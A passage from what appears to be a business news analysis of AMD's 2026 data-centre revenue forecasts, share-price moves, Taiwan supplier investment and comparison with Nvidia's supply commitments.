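A rough calculation supports her. If half of AMD's 2026 data-centre revenue, or about $17 billion, comes from server CPUs, doubling that gives $34 billion and leaves about $41 billion of the $75 billion for accelerators and racks. Three gigawatts at the Meta price would bring in only $30 billion. To reach $41 billion, AMD would have to deploy more than three gigawatts, charge more for each gigawatt, or sell many accelerators outside the Helios deployments.

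These forecasts depend on a few customers having buildings, electricity and money ready on time. Su said AMD had a clear view of all three for 2027. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic can still delay a site, and a one-gigawatt delay would affect a third of the year's planned deployments. AMD's forecast is therefore more vulnerable to a single customer than that of Nvidia, which also sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter to customers outside the largest cloud companies.

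### The share price since May

AMD's shares rose for most of the summer. They had about doubled for the year by the time of the Taiwan announcement, and by late June they were up roughly 150%, according to *amd raises 2030 server cpu tam above 120bn* on the investment site Rallies. In early August they fell 7% after hours when AMD reported its second-quarter results, even though revenue and profit had beaten expectations. S&P Global (2026) attributed the fall to higher than expected capital spending.

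In September AMD's market value reached $1 trillion, about 36% more than on 21 May, according to The Straits Times' *AMD sales forecast tops estimates on soaring AI chip demand* (2026). That equals roughly $613 a share, which is above the highest price target in Meta's warrant. The shares set a record in October, then fell with other technology shares as investors worried about a bubble in AI infrastructure and Intel published a weak forecast.

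By 3 November AMD's shares were up about 129% for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). They were perhaps 15% higher than when AMD announced the Taiwan investment. They rose another 5% to 8% in late trading that evening, after AMD published its results and forecasts.

Hendi Susanto, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said the shares' resilience suggested that investors expected AMD to keep gaining market share. Hargreaves Lansdown, however, expects investors to pay less for each dollar of AMD's profit as the company comes to resemble Nvidia and Broadcom, whose shares are much cheaper by that measure. AMD could then gain ground on Nvidia while its share price rises more slowly than its profits.

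### What the Taiwan money can have changed

The Taiwan investment can explain very little of AMD's growth so far. AMD had set the launch date for Helios six months before it announced the investment, and OpenAI and Meta had already signed. Designing an accelerator takes years, and AMD's suppliers had to start making parts for the third quarter's racks well before the racks shipped.

Any packaging machines that suppliers have ordered since 21 May cannot have added to AMD's third-quarter chip sales either. The wait for these machines is so long that one ordered that day would arrive in late December 2026 at the earliest, and engineers would then have to install and test it.

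Spending can increase supply sooner when it buys priority on existing production lines. AMD was already prepaying suppliers in the first half of 2026, and some of those payments may have sped up deliveries of Venice or the MI450 Series. AMD has not said how many extra chips it received this way. Helios arrived roughly on the schedule AMD had set in 2025, so the payments may have prevented a delay, but there is no sign that they brought the launch forward.

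Any effect is more likely to show up in the forecasts for 2027. Between August and November, AMD raised its forecast for server CPU growth from more than 70% to 100%. The change is worth about $5 billion, based on server revenue of $17 billion in 2026. Su said AMD had raised its forecasts because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply. She had visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, but she did not say how much of the extra supply came from the investment and how much from ordinary orders. The extra supply also included memory, which AMD does not buy from its Taiwanese investment partners.

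Nvidia's supply commitments have grown faster than AMD's, rising from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They were less than five times AMD's commitments in the spring and more than nine times by the summer, even though AMD's total also includes cloud capacity and software. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

Some of Nvidia's new agreements are with companies that AMD named as partners in May. In November Nvidia announced partnerships with Kinsus for substrates and SPIL for advanced packaging, and disclosed an agreement with Unimicron. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang left that month, said Nvidia could offer suppliers advance payments or other financial help so they can expand faster.
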